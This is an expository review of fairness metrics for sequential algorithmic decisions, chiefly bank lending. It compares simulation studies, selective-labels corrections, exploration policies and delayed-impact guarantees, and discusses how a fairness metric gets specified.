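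Automatic discounting also rewards delay. If a bank makes decisions monthly and uses γ_p = 0.99, the weight of an old refusal halves in just under six years. After twenty years it falls to about 9 per cent of its original value, even if the bank has done nothing to repair the harm.

Philosophers have a better argument for letting some old claims lapse. According to the *supersession thesis*, circumstances may change after an injustice so that the present demands of justice override the demand for redress. Lambrecht (2025) defends the possibility of redress against this thesis in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*. Even if the thesis is right, it does not support a fixed γ_p, because it concerns changes in circumstances, not the mere passage of time. For example, a severe new outbreak in country A may create a need that outweighs B's claim to catch up when that claim is only a month old, but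 if nothing relevant has changed, B's claim may be as strong after ten years as it was at the start.

How long a past decision should count may depend on how long its effects last. A missed flu vaccine may matter little once the next season's vaccine arrives, but a shop that closed for lack of a loan can leave its owner poorer for decades. A single γ_p would reduce the weight of both decisions at the same rate.

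## Should decisions or their consequences be compared?

A refused loan may leave someone poorer for decades, so a fairness metric could compare what happens to people instead of what the bank decides. Metrics based on approval rates or true positive rates compare decisions, while those based on gaps in credit scores or wealth compare consequences.

One argument for comparing decisions is that a bank controls its approvals, whereas its customers' wealth also depends on wages, rents and other lenders. Another is that the law often regulates decisions. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, mention the US rules against employment discrimination. The argument for comparing consequences, which also underlies long-run equality, is that equal approvals may still widen the gap between groups. The dispute is partly empirical.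 The choice would hardly matter if equal decisions reliably led to equal consequences, and researchers have tested whether they do by applying several criteria to the same simulated population.

### Equal opportunity over many rounds

Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes an early test in which D'Amour and others at Google extended Liu and colleagues' one-round lending model to 100 steps. One agent maximises profit, and the other does the same but must satisfy equality of opportunity at every step.

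The equal-opportunity agent sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising agent did. That group's scores then fell, and the credit gap ended up wider than under profit maximisation. But the group also received many more loans. Srinivasan notes that either agent could be considered better for this group, depending on whether loans or credit scores measure its welfare. The equal-opportunity agent also failed to meet the decision criterion over the whole run, because true positive rates were unequal overall even though they were equal at every step. This happened for the same reason as in Xu and colleagues' example of shifting demand.

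In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) investigated which settings drive long-run unfairness. They simulated lending 6,844 times under 768 combinations of settings, which varied the bank's goal, its caution, and how much repayments and defaults change a credit score. The choice between maximising profit and enforcing equal opportunity explained 76.5 per cent of the variation in unfairness, and maximising profit was fairer. The size of the score loss after a default explained only 1.4 per cent.

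That ranking depends on an unusual measure. She and colleagues subtracted the gap in approval rates at the start of a run from the largest gap during it. A bank that always approves blue applicants 30 percentage points more often than red ones would score a perfect 0, while a bank whose gap grows from 2 points to 10 would score 8. The ranking therefore compares how much each agent's approval gap grew, and an agent whose gap grew less could still have had the larger gap throughout.

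Their comparison of fairness with profit is more informative for this dispute. Some settings did very well on both profit and the approval gap, but limiting the growth of the credit-score gap conflicted with profit. A bank that is allowed to choose its own metric therefore has a financial reason to prefer one that compares decisions.

The most influential setting was sometimes outside the designer's control. In a simulation of opioid risk scores, the type of prediction model explained 97 per cent of the variation. In a simulation of predictive policing, the number of incidents discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69 per cent.

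### Two penalties in one simulated town

Palit and colleagues made the most direct comparison in July 2026 with their lending simulator, Eutopia. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from a dataset of real incomes. Men start with $13,200 more on average. Each person has a fixed chance of default between 5 and 25 per cent, which depends on their wealth rank within their own group, so men and women are equally risky overall. The bank charges 18 per cent interest, and a borrower who repays gains 17 per cent of the loan.

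The bank maximises

profit − λ · gap

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The gap is either the difference in true positive rates or the difference in average wealth. After each episode of 200 decision steps, λ rises if the gap is above a tolerance and falls if it is below. The tolerance is 10 percentage points for true positive rates and 12 per cent of average wealth for the wealth gap. When the penalty is on wealth, the training signal rewards loans that should enrich the poorer group and penalises loans that should enrich the richer one.

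To account for how people will respond, the main learner simulates a simplified version of the population during training and calculates how each decision would change later wealth and later applications. An ordinary learner treats the population as fixed. Palit and colleagues trained each learner for 1,000 episodes, then deployed it for 3,000 more while it continued to learn. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

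The table compares the anticipating learner's results with those of a bank that refuses everyone. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Bank's objective | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain ÷ women's | Loans per man, per woman | Men, women who never got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 | – | – |
| Profit, opportunity gap penalised | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 | 318, 80 | 24%, 21% |
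| Profit, wealth gap penalised, λ adjusts | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 | 243, 227 | 0%, 0% |
| Profit, wealth gap penalised, λ fixed at 1.87 | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 | 174, 161 | 1%, 1% |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 13.2 | – | 0, 0 | 100%, 100% |

Penalising the opportunity gap cost the bank less than 1 per cent of its profit and changed little. Penalising the wealth gap with a fixed weight cost about a third of the profit and almost equalised the groups' gains. These figures imply that the average woman's gain rose from about 360 under the opportunity penalty to 740 under the fixed wealth penalty, while the average man's fell from about 1,430 to 770.

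The average gain across everyone was about a sixth lower, so the gap narrowed partly because men gained less. The version with an adjustable λ avoided this. Its average gain was higher than under the opportunity penalty because it approved about three quarters of all applications, but it left the bank with only 1.30 million.

### Why the opportunity penalty switched itself off

Under the opportunity penalty, λ fell almost to zero within 40 episodes and stayed there for more than 93 per cent of the deployment. The bank had met its target and went back to maximising profit. It approved 65 per cent of men's applications and 65 per cent of women's, and these rates stayed equal while the groups' wealth diverged.

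They diverged because men applied more. Over the whole deployment, men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so equal approval rates gave men four times as many loans. In the simulator, a group's basic application rate is proportional to

max( 0.5, 2·[1 + 2·(group's average wealth ÷ overall average − 1)] )

If men average 110 and women 90, the overall average is 100 and the application rates are 2.4 for men and 1.6 for women. Men then apply 1.5 times as often as women, receive more loans, get richer and apply even more often. Each approval also briefly raises the application rate of the borrower's group. By the end, about 12 per cent of men but under 2 per cent of women received a loan in each episode.

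A true positive rate cannot reflect this change because it counts only people who apply. Xu and colleagues' long-term benefit rate wouldn't reflect it either, because it divides approvals by applications. The wealth gap keeps reopening as richer people apply more, so λ has to keep rising to close it. In the version where this weight was adjustable, it was at its upper limit in about half of all episodes.

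The bank could instead compare loans per member of each group, whether or not they apply, an option the experiment left out. This would still compare decisions, but the opportunity-penalised bank would fail it badly, with 318 loans per man and 80 per woman. The failure in Eutopia therefore comes from counting only applicants, and does not show that every comparison of decisions would fail.

Group averages also don't show how many people receive nothing. Under the opportunity penalty, about a quarter of men and a fifth of women never received a loan in 3,000 episodes. A bank has little reason to lend to the riskiest people in either group, and the opportunity penalty doesn't add one, because it only counts applicants whom the simulator labels creditworthy. Under the wealth penalty, a loan to anyone in the poorer group helps close the gap, so almost everyone received a loan. The fixed-weight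 version still distributed loans unevenly, and the tenth of each group with the most loans received about a fifth of the group's total.

### Testing the Eutopia result

Palit and colleagues judged the policies mainly by the wealth gap, which favored the bank trained to reduce it. But that bank also did well on measures that were not in its objective. Far fewer people went without a loan, and the fixed-weight version had a final difference in approval rates of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 under the opportunity penalty.

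That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it varied by 11 points across seeds under the wealth penalty, compared with 1.3 under the opportunity penalty. Along the way, with an adjustable λ, the bank's cumulative approval rate was 35 points higher for women around episode 200 and 12 points higher for men around episode 1,500. Someone who thinks each applicant deserves equal treatment when they apply would object to both gaps.

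The spread across seeds also weakens the headline figures. Each published gap is the absolute value of the average over ten runs, so a run in which men finish ahead offsets one in which women do. For the wealth penalty with an adjustable λ, this gives a gap of 72, with a standard deviation of 298, but the average size of the gap within a single run was 252. The fixed-weight gap of 46.5 has a standard deviation of 82, so some towns must have ended up with a gap considerably wider than 46.5. Even 252 is much smaller than 1,087, however, so the broad ranking still holds.

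The link between wealth and applications is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Palit and colleagues did not vary that link directly, but they did vary how strongly loans raise wealth and later applications. They tested this only for the wealth penalty with an adjustable λ. Halving this effect reduced the average gap within a run from 252 to 96. Doubling it raised the average gap to 1,201, and the penalty contained the gap in some runs but not in others. Doubling the initial wealth gap raised the final gap to 673. The wealth penalty was least reliable where the feedback it was meant to counteract was strongest.

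Other assumptions about applications are just as plausible. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates lending in which people can opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. If real applicants behave this way, fair decisions have the good consequence of keeping people in the market.

Eutopia also assumes that borrowers lose nothing when they default, which rules out the over-lending that Liu and colleagues found. The assumption matters less in this simulator because even the riskiest person repays 75 per cent of the time, so a loan would hurt that person on average only if they lost more than three times as much from a default as they gained from a repayment. With riskier borrowers, though, a bank might close a measured wealth gap with loans that harm the people who take them.

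The time scale is another reason for caution. Under the opportunity penalty, the wealth gap stayed below 150 for the first 900 episodes. The bank's profits by then imply roughly 50 loans of about $30,000 per person. Real borrowers take far fewer, so the eventual gap of 1,087 is better evidence of the direction of the feedback than of what a bank's customers would experience in a lifetime.

**The role of anticipation** is less clear than Palit and colleagues suggest. They conclude that long-term equity needs both a wealth-based objective and a learner that anticipates people's responses. But their appendix reports that Soft Actor-Critic, which does not anticipate responses, reached a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million with the wealth penalty, better than the anticipating learner on both counts. They set it aside as a baseline because it settled on nearly the same credit cut-off whatever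 the objective. That is a fair reason not to use it to study how learners respond to penalties, but a bank would care more about the gap and the profit.

The same learner's behaviour is evidence against judging a policy by its approval rates. It approved 53 per cent of men's applications and 55 per cent of women's under both penalties, but the final wealth gap was 8 with the wealth penalty and 1,511 with the opportunity penalty.

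### Why simulations disagree about profit-seeking

In the Google simulations, the profit-maximising bank left a smaller credit gap than the equal-opportunity bank. In Eutopia, the two policies were about equally harmful. The final gap was 1,181 under profit-seeking and 1,087 under equal opportunity, but the equal-opportunity gap varied by 332 across seeds, so the difference is too small to favour either policy.

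A bank can do harm in different ways in the two models. In the Google model, the pool of applicants is fixed and a default lowers the borrower's score, so the main danger is lending too much to people who cannot repay, which equal opportunity can push a bank to do. In Eutopia, defaulting doesn't hurt borrowers and applications rise and fall with wealth, so the main danger is that one group gradually stops applying, which neither profit-seeking nor equal opportunity prevents.

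Zhang (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, reaches a matching conclusion by analysis. Static fairness constraints can either promote equality or worsen disparity, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications and on how group membership affects their features. Because the result depends on these factors, agreement between simulations that make the same assumptions about them can mean little. Zhang and colleagues note that their lending results agree with Liu and colleagues' theory, but they took their lending dynamics from that paper and from the Google simulations, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

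### Trying to satisfy both

A designer who finds both arguments persuasive can require fair decisions now and more equal circumstances later. Hu and colleagues do this with two separate mechanisms. In their lending experiment, the short-term criterion is equality of opportunity over the last 300 steps, and the long-term criterion is the 1-Wasserstein distance (defined earlier) between the groups' credit scores.

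The short-term mechanism directly reverses a decision if doing so would reduce the opportunity gap and the policy gave both options similar probabilities. Suppose the policy would approve an applicant with probability 0.55 and refuse with probability 0.45. The difference is 0.10, so a threshold of 0.20 allows the switch. An applicant with a 0.90 chance of approval keeps the original decision, because the difference is 0.80. This limits the damage to profit, since the system reverses decisions only where the bank's policy slightly favored one option.

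The long-term mechanism alters the training signal. Let Δ_s be the current opportunity gap, and let Δ_l(t) be the distance between the groups' scores at step t. The training signal for each action gains a term proportional to

min( 0, Δ_l(t) − Δ_l(t+1) ) if Δ_s > 0.05

max( 0, Δ_l(t) − Δ_l(t+1) ) if Δ_s ≤ 0.05

The term penalizes an action if decisions are unfair now and the groups' scores move apart, and rewards it if decisions are fair now and the scores move closer. In the other two cases, the criteria conflict and the term is zero, so the bank's ordinary reward determines which criterion takes priority.

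Hu and colleagues justify the long-term target with a bound. If the approval probability never changes by more than L per point of credit score, the gap in approval rates is at most L times the distance between the groups. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 5 points, the gap is at most 5 percentage points. On this account, equal circumstances eventually lead to equal decisions. However, the bound does not cover a sharp cut-off. If every red applicant scores 699, every blue applicant scores 701 and the bank requires 700, the distance is only 2 points but the approval gap is 100 percentage points.

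Hu and colleagues tested their method in three simulations, against Yu and colleagues' fairness method among others. In lending, both methods kept the opportunity gap below 0.1 and earned similar profits. The gap between the groups' credit scores kept shrinking under Hu and colleagues' method but grew under Yu and colleagues', which had the worst long-term result of all the methods tested. In the other two simulations, of incident monitoring and vaccination, Hu and colleagues' method again gave the most equal long-term circumstances, while Yu and colleagues' gave the fairest short-term decisions. In those two simulations, pursuing both aims meant giving up some short-term fairness for long-term equality.

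The lending test also leaves out the problem that made equal opportunity fail in Eutopia. Each applicant is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the bank has done before, so neither group can gradually stop applying. The distance measure also permits levelling down.

### What field evidence could settle

None of these studies follows real borrowers. Palit and colleagues explain that ordinary credit datasets record what happened under one fixed lending rule, so they cannot show how people would respond to another. Testing rules that researchers expect to harm a protected group would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. Similarly, She and colleagues call a full real-world test of their simulations extremely challenging and ethically questionable.

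Smaller studies could still test the assumptions that differ between the simulations. A lender could randomly approve some applicants just below its cut-off, then follow both the approved and the refused for several years. Comparing their wealth and credit records would show whether an extra loan helps such people, and whether it helps one group more than the other. Counting their later applications would show how strongly approval and refusal affect whether people apply again. To learn whether wealth itself makes people apply, researchers would also need to follow residents who never applied, for example in areas where incomes rose for reasons unrelated to lending.

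If these studies found that extra loans help both groups equally and that neither group applies less as it falls behind, equal approval rates would be a reasonable guide to equal consequences, and they are much easier to audit. If one group kept withdrawing, as women do in Eutopia, a test that covers only applicants would be inadequate, even if the bank fully met it. The studies could not show how much of a gap a bank should be responsible for when its customers' wages or inheritances caused most of it.

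## Can the chosen metric be measured?

A bank may have an exact formula for the quantity it wants to equalise and still be unable to calculate it, because it does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 red and 100 blue applicants would repay, and the bank approves 40 of the red ones and 80 of the blue ones. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. But if the bank looks only at its borrowers, it finds rates of 40 out of 40 and 80 out of 80, and so measures a gap of zero, the error Valdrighi and colleagues warn about. A penalty based on that measured gap never changes the bank's policy.

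They find a similar problem with *qualification parity*, which compares the share of each whole group that would repay. If the bank checks only its borrowers, it can pass by choosing borrowers who repay at the same rate in both groups, however much the groups' overall rates differ.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The obvious remedy is to train a model on borrowers, use it to guess what refused applicants would have done, and calculate the gap from the real and guessed outcomes together. Let r be the share of a group that the bank refuses. Let ε be the model's average error on those people, meaning their predicted repayment rate minus their true one. With blue as group 1 and red as group 0, Valdrighi and colleagues show that for qualification parity

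observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose the bank refuses 20 per cent of blue and 60 per cent of red applicants, and the model overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups. The bank would then measure a true gap of 0.10 as 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.06, because it relies on the model three times as often for red applicants as for blue ones.

An agent trained on the observed gap can exploit this. If it refuses 80 per cent of red applicants instead of 60, and the model overestimates repayment by the same amount for the newly refused, the observed gap falls to 0.04. Red residents are no more able to repay than before, and fewer of them have loans.

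When a bank measures equality of opportunity, pessimism about refused applicants hides the gap between groups. Suppose half of all red applicants would repay and the bank approves 40 per cent of those, or 20 per cent of the group. The true positive rate is then 40 per cent. If the model predicts repayment for only half of the refused applicants who would have repaid, who make up 30 per cent of the group, the bank calculates a rate of 20/(20 + 15), or 57 per cent. If the bank assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted, it calculates 100 per cent, the same result it would get by counting only its borrowers.

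### An algorithm that tests its own refusals

Valdrighi and colleagues give conditions under which the bank can trust the observed gap. For qualification parity, the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the observed gap is at most ω/2 and

r₁|ε₁| + r₀|ε₀| ≤ ω/2

If ω = 0.05, the refusal rates are those above, and the errors are equal in both groups, the model may be wrong by only about 3 percentage points.

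The bank cannot observe ε but can estimate it from borrowers who resemble the people it refuses. If a type of applicant is four times as common among the refused as among everyone the bank has ever accepted, the model's error on each such borrower counts four times. This works only if the bank has accepted some people of every type it now refuses. The estimate also needs a safety margin, which grows as the two populations diverge and shrinks as the bank collects more data.

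The published proof has a gap here. It sets an upper limit on ε but treats it as a limit on the error's magnitude. An error of −0.3 is below an upper limit of 0.05, but its magnitude is six times that limit. So the guarantee as written does not rule out severe pessimism, the kind of error that hides a gap in equality of opportunity. Setting a lower limit in the same way would repair the proof.

The resulting algorithm, SELLF, repeats three steps:

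1. It decides on applicants with some randomness, records what borrowers do, and fills in predictions for the rest.
2. It retrains the prediction model, giving more weight to borrowers of types it has seldom accepted.
3. It adjusts its policy to raise profit, with one penalty if the observed gap exceeds ω/2 and another if the people it refuses differ too much from those it has accepted.

The second penalty gives the agent a reason to lend to unfamiliar applicants, especially in a group it often refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF on simulated borrowers based on US credit scores, with equality of opportunity as the criterion and a tolerance of 0.05. The profits below exclude the 1,000 units each agent started with.

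| Agent | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, using borrowers' outcomes | 0.37 | 627 |
| Xu and colleagues' method, using borrowers' outcomes | 0.30 | 630 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, given everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an approval probability below 25% | 0.05 | 326 |

The earlier fairness methods did little better than pure profit-seeking, because the gap they were trying to close always appeared to be zero. SELLF closed most of the true gap but gave up about 60 per cent of the profit. That loss looks much smaller in the published totals, 1,246 against 1,625, because they include the starting balance. The researchers trained each algorithm only once, so SELLF's small lead over the agent with full information may be due to chance.

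SELLF did less well on other criteria. When the lending agents aimed for qualification parity, they all ended with a gap of 0.42, even the one that knew the true outcomes. People with the lowest scores defaulted more often than they repaid, so extra loans lowered their scores further, and better measurement could not help. When the aim was an equal share of correct decisions in each group, SELLF's additional lending left a gap of 0.07, compared with 0.04 for the profit-only agent. In a bail simulation, two agents, including a version of SELLF, had no gap in equality of opportunity because they released nobody.

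### Why uncertainty falls unevenly

SELLF has to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse, because a bank with a fixed cut-off gets no evidence about anyone below it. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that if such a bank starts by refusing people who would be profitable, retraining on its own borrowers can fail to correct the mistake. They recommend policies that give these people some chance of acceptance. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, similarly finds that a decision-maker maximising its average reward over an infinite horizon does best by giving every type of applicant some chance. This result does not carry over to a decision-maker that discounts future rewards.

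Missing outcomes are only one of the things a lender does not know. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, distinguish six kinds of uncertainty:

| Kind | What the decision-maker does not know |
|---|---|
| Desired state | How much of the existing inequality it should correct |
| Representation | How far its data differ from the population |
| Measurement | How well the recorded features capture what matters |
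| Model | How close its model is to the best one |
| Prediction | How reliable the forecast is for a particular person |
| Feedback | What would have happened under the opposite decision |

Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that lenders used to exclude, because lenders have fewer records of them. Suppose a bank has records of 100 red borrowers of a certain type and 10,000 similar blue borrowers, and 78 per cent of each group repaid. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 70 to 86 per cent for the red borrowers and from about 77 to 79 per cent for the blue ones. If the bank needs a repayment rate of 80 per cent to break even, it refuses both groups. It is almost certainly right about the blue applicants, but it could easily be wrong about the red ones, and it won't find out because it gets no repayment records from applicants it refuses.

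Lee and colleagues describe one rule that approves anyone whose interval extends above the cut-off. In this example, it accepts the red applicants and refuses the blue ones. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the rule responds to uncertainty and does not favour any group as such. Exact meritocratic fairness would still forbid the rule.

### What exploration achieved

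Lee and colleagues simulated a lender over ten quarters and added different biases to its data. Three versions of the lender explored by reserving a small share of each quarter's decisions for borderline applicants. The first picked these applicants at random, the second favoured those more likely to repay, and the third picked among those whose confidence intervals included the cut-off. None of the three had a fairness constraint. Across the bias settings, the second and third tended to leave smaller gaps in approval rates than a lender that never explored, and the second was also the most profitable in nearly every setting. But no method was best against every bias, and all left substantial gaps when the recorded features were distorted in a way that depended on group membership.

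The paper's main text gives more prominence to a method that does not explore, but adds the predicted profit from refused applicants to the training objective. This method narrowed the gaps most when the repayment records were biased. In the appendix, however, it was consistently the least profitable method and had the worst gaps when applicants' recorded resources were biased. The printed formula is also flawed because it credits the lender with predicted profit on loans it refused, so the model can raise its score just by predicting more repayments among people whose outcomes it never observes.

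The task was easier in the simulation than it would be for a real lender. The simulated lender knew every applicant's outcome in the first quarter, and the researchers measured fairness against true outcomes that only the simulator could supply.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), the hiring study that tested a bonus for uncertainty, also provides evidence from real applicants. It reports that the bonus would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4 to 24.3 per cent. An ordinary prediction model, which also learned from new outcomes but gave no bonus for uncertainty, would have cut that share to 4.2 per cent.

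The firm never learned whether the applicants it did not interview would have been hired, so Li and colleagues used three checks. One looked only at interviewed applicants and found that those with high algorithmic scores were more likely to be hired, while those the recruiters preferred were not. Another gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those not interviewed. By this estimate, the firm would have hired 27 per cent of the exploring algorithm's choices and 32 per cent of the ordinary model's, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters'. This estimate assumes that recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data.

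The third check tested that assumption. The firm randomly assigned applicants to screeners, who varied in leniency. People chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not using valuable hidden information. A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness could run the same check without adding any randomness. However, the firm itself decides who is hired, so a bias in its final decisions would affect all three checks.

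### Objections to experimenting on applicants

Random decisions can give two similar people different answers. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach non-discrimination law in Europe, and suggest that it also conflicts with individual fairness. The second objection is weaker, because Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness compares probabilities. Giving two identical applicants the same 60 per cent chance of a loan satisfies it, even if only one gets the loan. A court may care more about the result than the probability, and Lee and colleagues leave the legal question open.

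The uncertainty bonus avoids a lottery, since everyone with the same features gets the same answer at a given time. But it makes an applicant's prospects depend partly on how many similar people the bank has already served.

Exploration may also take too long to help the people it affects. Lee and colleagues point out that in Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, random policies did not overtake fixed ones until the fiftieth step. At one step per quarter, that would take more than twelve years. Customers may reject the process in the meantime, because people judge the fairness of a random procedure partly by how familiar it is.

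How serious these objections are depends on what the random decision does to the person. When Lee and colleagues' lenders explore, they use chance only to approve borderline applicants, which is easier to defend than rejecting a well-qualified applicant at random. But their lending budget is fixed, so an exploratory loan can displace another applicant. The loan may also hurt its recipient, as over-lending does in Liu, Dean and colleagues' credit model. If a bank explores most where it has the least data, the previously excluded group bears most of that risk. Small trial loans would limit the damage, but a court that detains people to test its predictions has no comparable safeguard.

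### Guarantees about later effects

Some outcomes are observable even for people whom the bank refuses. It cannot learn whether they would have repaid, but it may be able to find out what they have saved two years later. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, use such data to test a new decision model before anyone deploys it. Let I be the later outcome, such as a savings rate, and τ the lowest acceptable average for a group. Their algorithm, ELF, guarantees that

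Pr( τ − E[ I | group ] ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the expectation is the group's average outcome under the model that ELF returns. With δ = 0.1, the chance of returning a model that fails the requirement is at most 10 per cent.

ELF chooses a candidate model using one part of the data and tests it on the other. All the outcomes in the data followed the old model's decisions, so ELF weights each outcome by how likely the new model is to make the same decision, relative to the old one. Suppose the old model approved one type of applicant with probability 0.2 and the new model would approve them with probability 0.6. For these applicants, outcomes after approval count three times as much, and outcomes after refusal count half as much. If the resulting confidence bound fails the test, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

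The bank needs a record of each person's features, group and decision, the probability of that decision under the old model, and the later outcome. The old model must have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make, which rules out data from a strict cut-off. The world must also have stayed the same since those decisions, which are at least two years old if the outcome is measured after two years. Finally, a decision must affect a person in the same way whichever model makes it. This would fail in a town like Eutopia, where each approval makes other members of the group more likely to apply.

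Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, with one requirement for Black youth and another for white youth. In 500 trials for each sample size, ELF never returned a model that failed either requirement. Methods that enforced static criteria always failed the requirement for Black youth. ELF returned no model when given fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 it returned one in 91 per cent of trials. With 1,000 records, its predictions were 83 per cent accurate, compared with over 90 per cent for the other methods. The researchers generated the later outcomes with a formula they wrote, so the experiment tests the statistical guarantee but provides no evidence about what helps young people.

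The guarantee is also narrower than the word "fairness" suggests. In this experiment, τ was each group's average outcome under the old model, so the new model only had to avoid making either group worse off. A model that greatly improved outcomes for white youth and left them unchanged for Black youth would pass. When ELF finds no solution, the old model stays in use, although it may be unfair too.

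### Choosing a metric with no missing labels

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by using demographic parity, which does not depend on who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis for that reason. Calculating the gap does not require a model to predict missing outcomes, so an agent has no prediction errors to exploit, and nobody has to lend at random.

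The bank can measure the fairness gap but not how many mistakes it makes, because it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 400 of 1,000 red applicants, and 80 of them default. Its error rate for this group is 8 per cent if none of the 600 refused applicants would have repaid, and 68 per cent if all of them would have. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study this combination of an observable fairness gap and a partly unknown error rate in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The problem also affects legal disputes over whether a less discriminatory rule would be about as accurate, because an accuracy figure based only on accepted applicants may be wrong.

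An auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion despite the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez give a test for whether the current rule could be efficient under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct an alternative that makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the approval gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the test is inconclusive, the auditor needs further assumptions or new data. One common assumption is that applicants the bank refused would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded features.

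A bank can also report the share of its borrowers in each group who repay, because it observes those outcomes. This would expose a bank that meets demographic parity by choosing red borrowers carelessly. But neither this share nor the approval rate counts the reliable people whom the bank refused. In the first example of this section, the bank's records would not identify the 60 refused red applicants who would have repaid, and a bank with equal approval rates could refuse just as many.

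## Who chooses the metric, and how exactly can it be written down?

Even with complete repayment records, a bank would still have to choose a metric. Suppose its directors adopt the policy "Treat both groups fairly over the year." A programmer turning this into a formula must settle at least eight questions that it leaves open. The table gives two possible answers to each.

| Open question | One answer | Another answer |
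|---|---|---|
| Which groups? | Red and blue residents | Red men, red women, blue men and blue women |
| Which benefit? | Getting a loan | Change in wealth |
| Compared among whom? | Applicants | All residents |
| Combined how? | The gap between groups | The worst-off group's figure |
| Assessed when? | Every month | At the end of the year |
| Remembering how much? | Every decision counts equally | Recent decisions count more |
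| With what tolerance? | Within 2 points of the target | Within 10 points |
| At what cost to profit? | At most 5 per cent | Whatever the target requires |

If each of the eight questions has two possible answers, there are 2⁸ = 256 metrics, and with three answers each there are 6,561. Some of these will rank the bank's policies identically, but changing one answer can reverse which policy counts as fair. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents of each colour, and 400 blue and 200 red residents apply. A bank that approves half of each group's applicants has no gap among applicants, but it lends to 20 per cent of blue residents and 10 per cent of red ones. If it instead approves 45 per cent of blue applicants and 75 per cent of red ones, the gap is 30 points among applicants and only 3 among residents. With a tolerance of 5 points, the first policy passes only if the metric compares applicants,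 and the second passes only if it compares residents.

The choice of groups matters just as much. Suppose 100 people apply from each of the four groups in the first row, and the bank approves every red man, every blue woman and nobody else. Red applicants, blue applicants, men and women each have an approval rate of 50 per cent, but no red woman gets a loan. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* cites work by Kearns and others on this problem, known as *gerrymandering*.

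### Values, vagueness and missing facts

People may leave a question open because they disagree about what is right, because they never thought about it, or because they lack a fact. Two directors may know exactly how much of the wealth gap comes from wages and still disagree about whether the bank should make up for it. Neither more data nor more careful wording will end that disagreement. The phrase "over the year" is merely vague, and the directors might agree at once if someone asked whether they meant the calendar year or any twelve months. Whether a refusal does lasting harm is a question of fact, which a study of applicants near the cut-off could help answer.

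A single question can involve all three problems. How much an old refusal should count depends on how long its effects last, on whether claims for redress should ever lapse, and on what the directors meant by "the year". Treating this weight as a purely technical setting hides the disagreement about values, but people who treat it as a purely moral matter may argue for years over a factual question, such as how long the effects last, that they could have answered with a survey.

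Lee and colleagues list the question of how much existing inequality to correct as an uncertainty. The label is a little misleading, because a lender with perfect data would still have to decide how much to correct.

### Learning a metric from judgements

Someone may be able to recognise unfair treatment without being able to write a formula for it. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, designed an algorithm for this case. In each round, a bank chooses one of k applicants at random, with probabilities that it sets itself. A regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" then names every pair of applicants i and j for whom

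|πᵢ − πⱼ| > d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here πᵢ is applicant i's chance of selection, xᵢ lists the applicant's features, and d is the distance between two people that Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness requires. The regulator never states d, and the bank has to infer it from the objections. Gillen and colleagues assume that d has the form

d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖

where the unknown matrix A rescales and mixes the features before the formula measures ordinary distance. In the simpler version, where the bank already knows the expected rewards, each round goes as follows:

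1. The algorithm guesses the distance between every pair of applicants.
2. It finds the probabilities that earn the most without exceeding any guessed distance.
3. If the regulator objects to a pair, the algorithm lowers its guess. If the regulator accepts a pair whose chances differ by the full guessed distance, the algorithm learns that the guess was not too large.

Suppose the regulator cares about income but not postcode, and two applicants have the same income. Their true distance is 0. The bank guesses 0.3 because they live in different areas, and gives them chances of 0.65 and 0.35. The regulator objects, so the bank learns that it weighted postcode too heavily, but not by how much.

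With n features, the number of rounds that contain a violation larger than ε is at most of the order of

k²·n²·log(n/ε)

For a fixed ε, this limit does not depend on how long the process runs. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples it. The full algorithm also learns the rewards. Its total loss compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Unlike the meritocratic rule, the method keeps the regulator's idea of fairness separate from the bank's reward.

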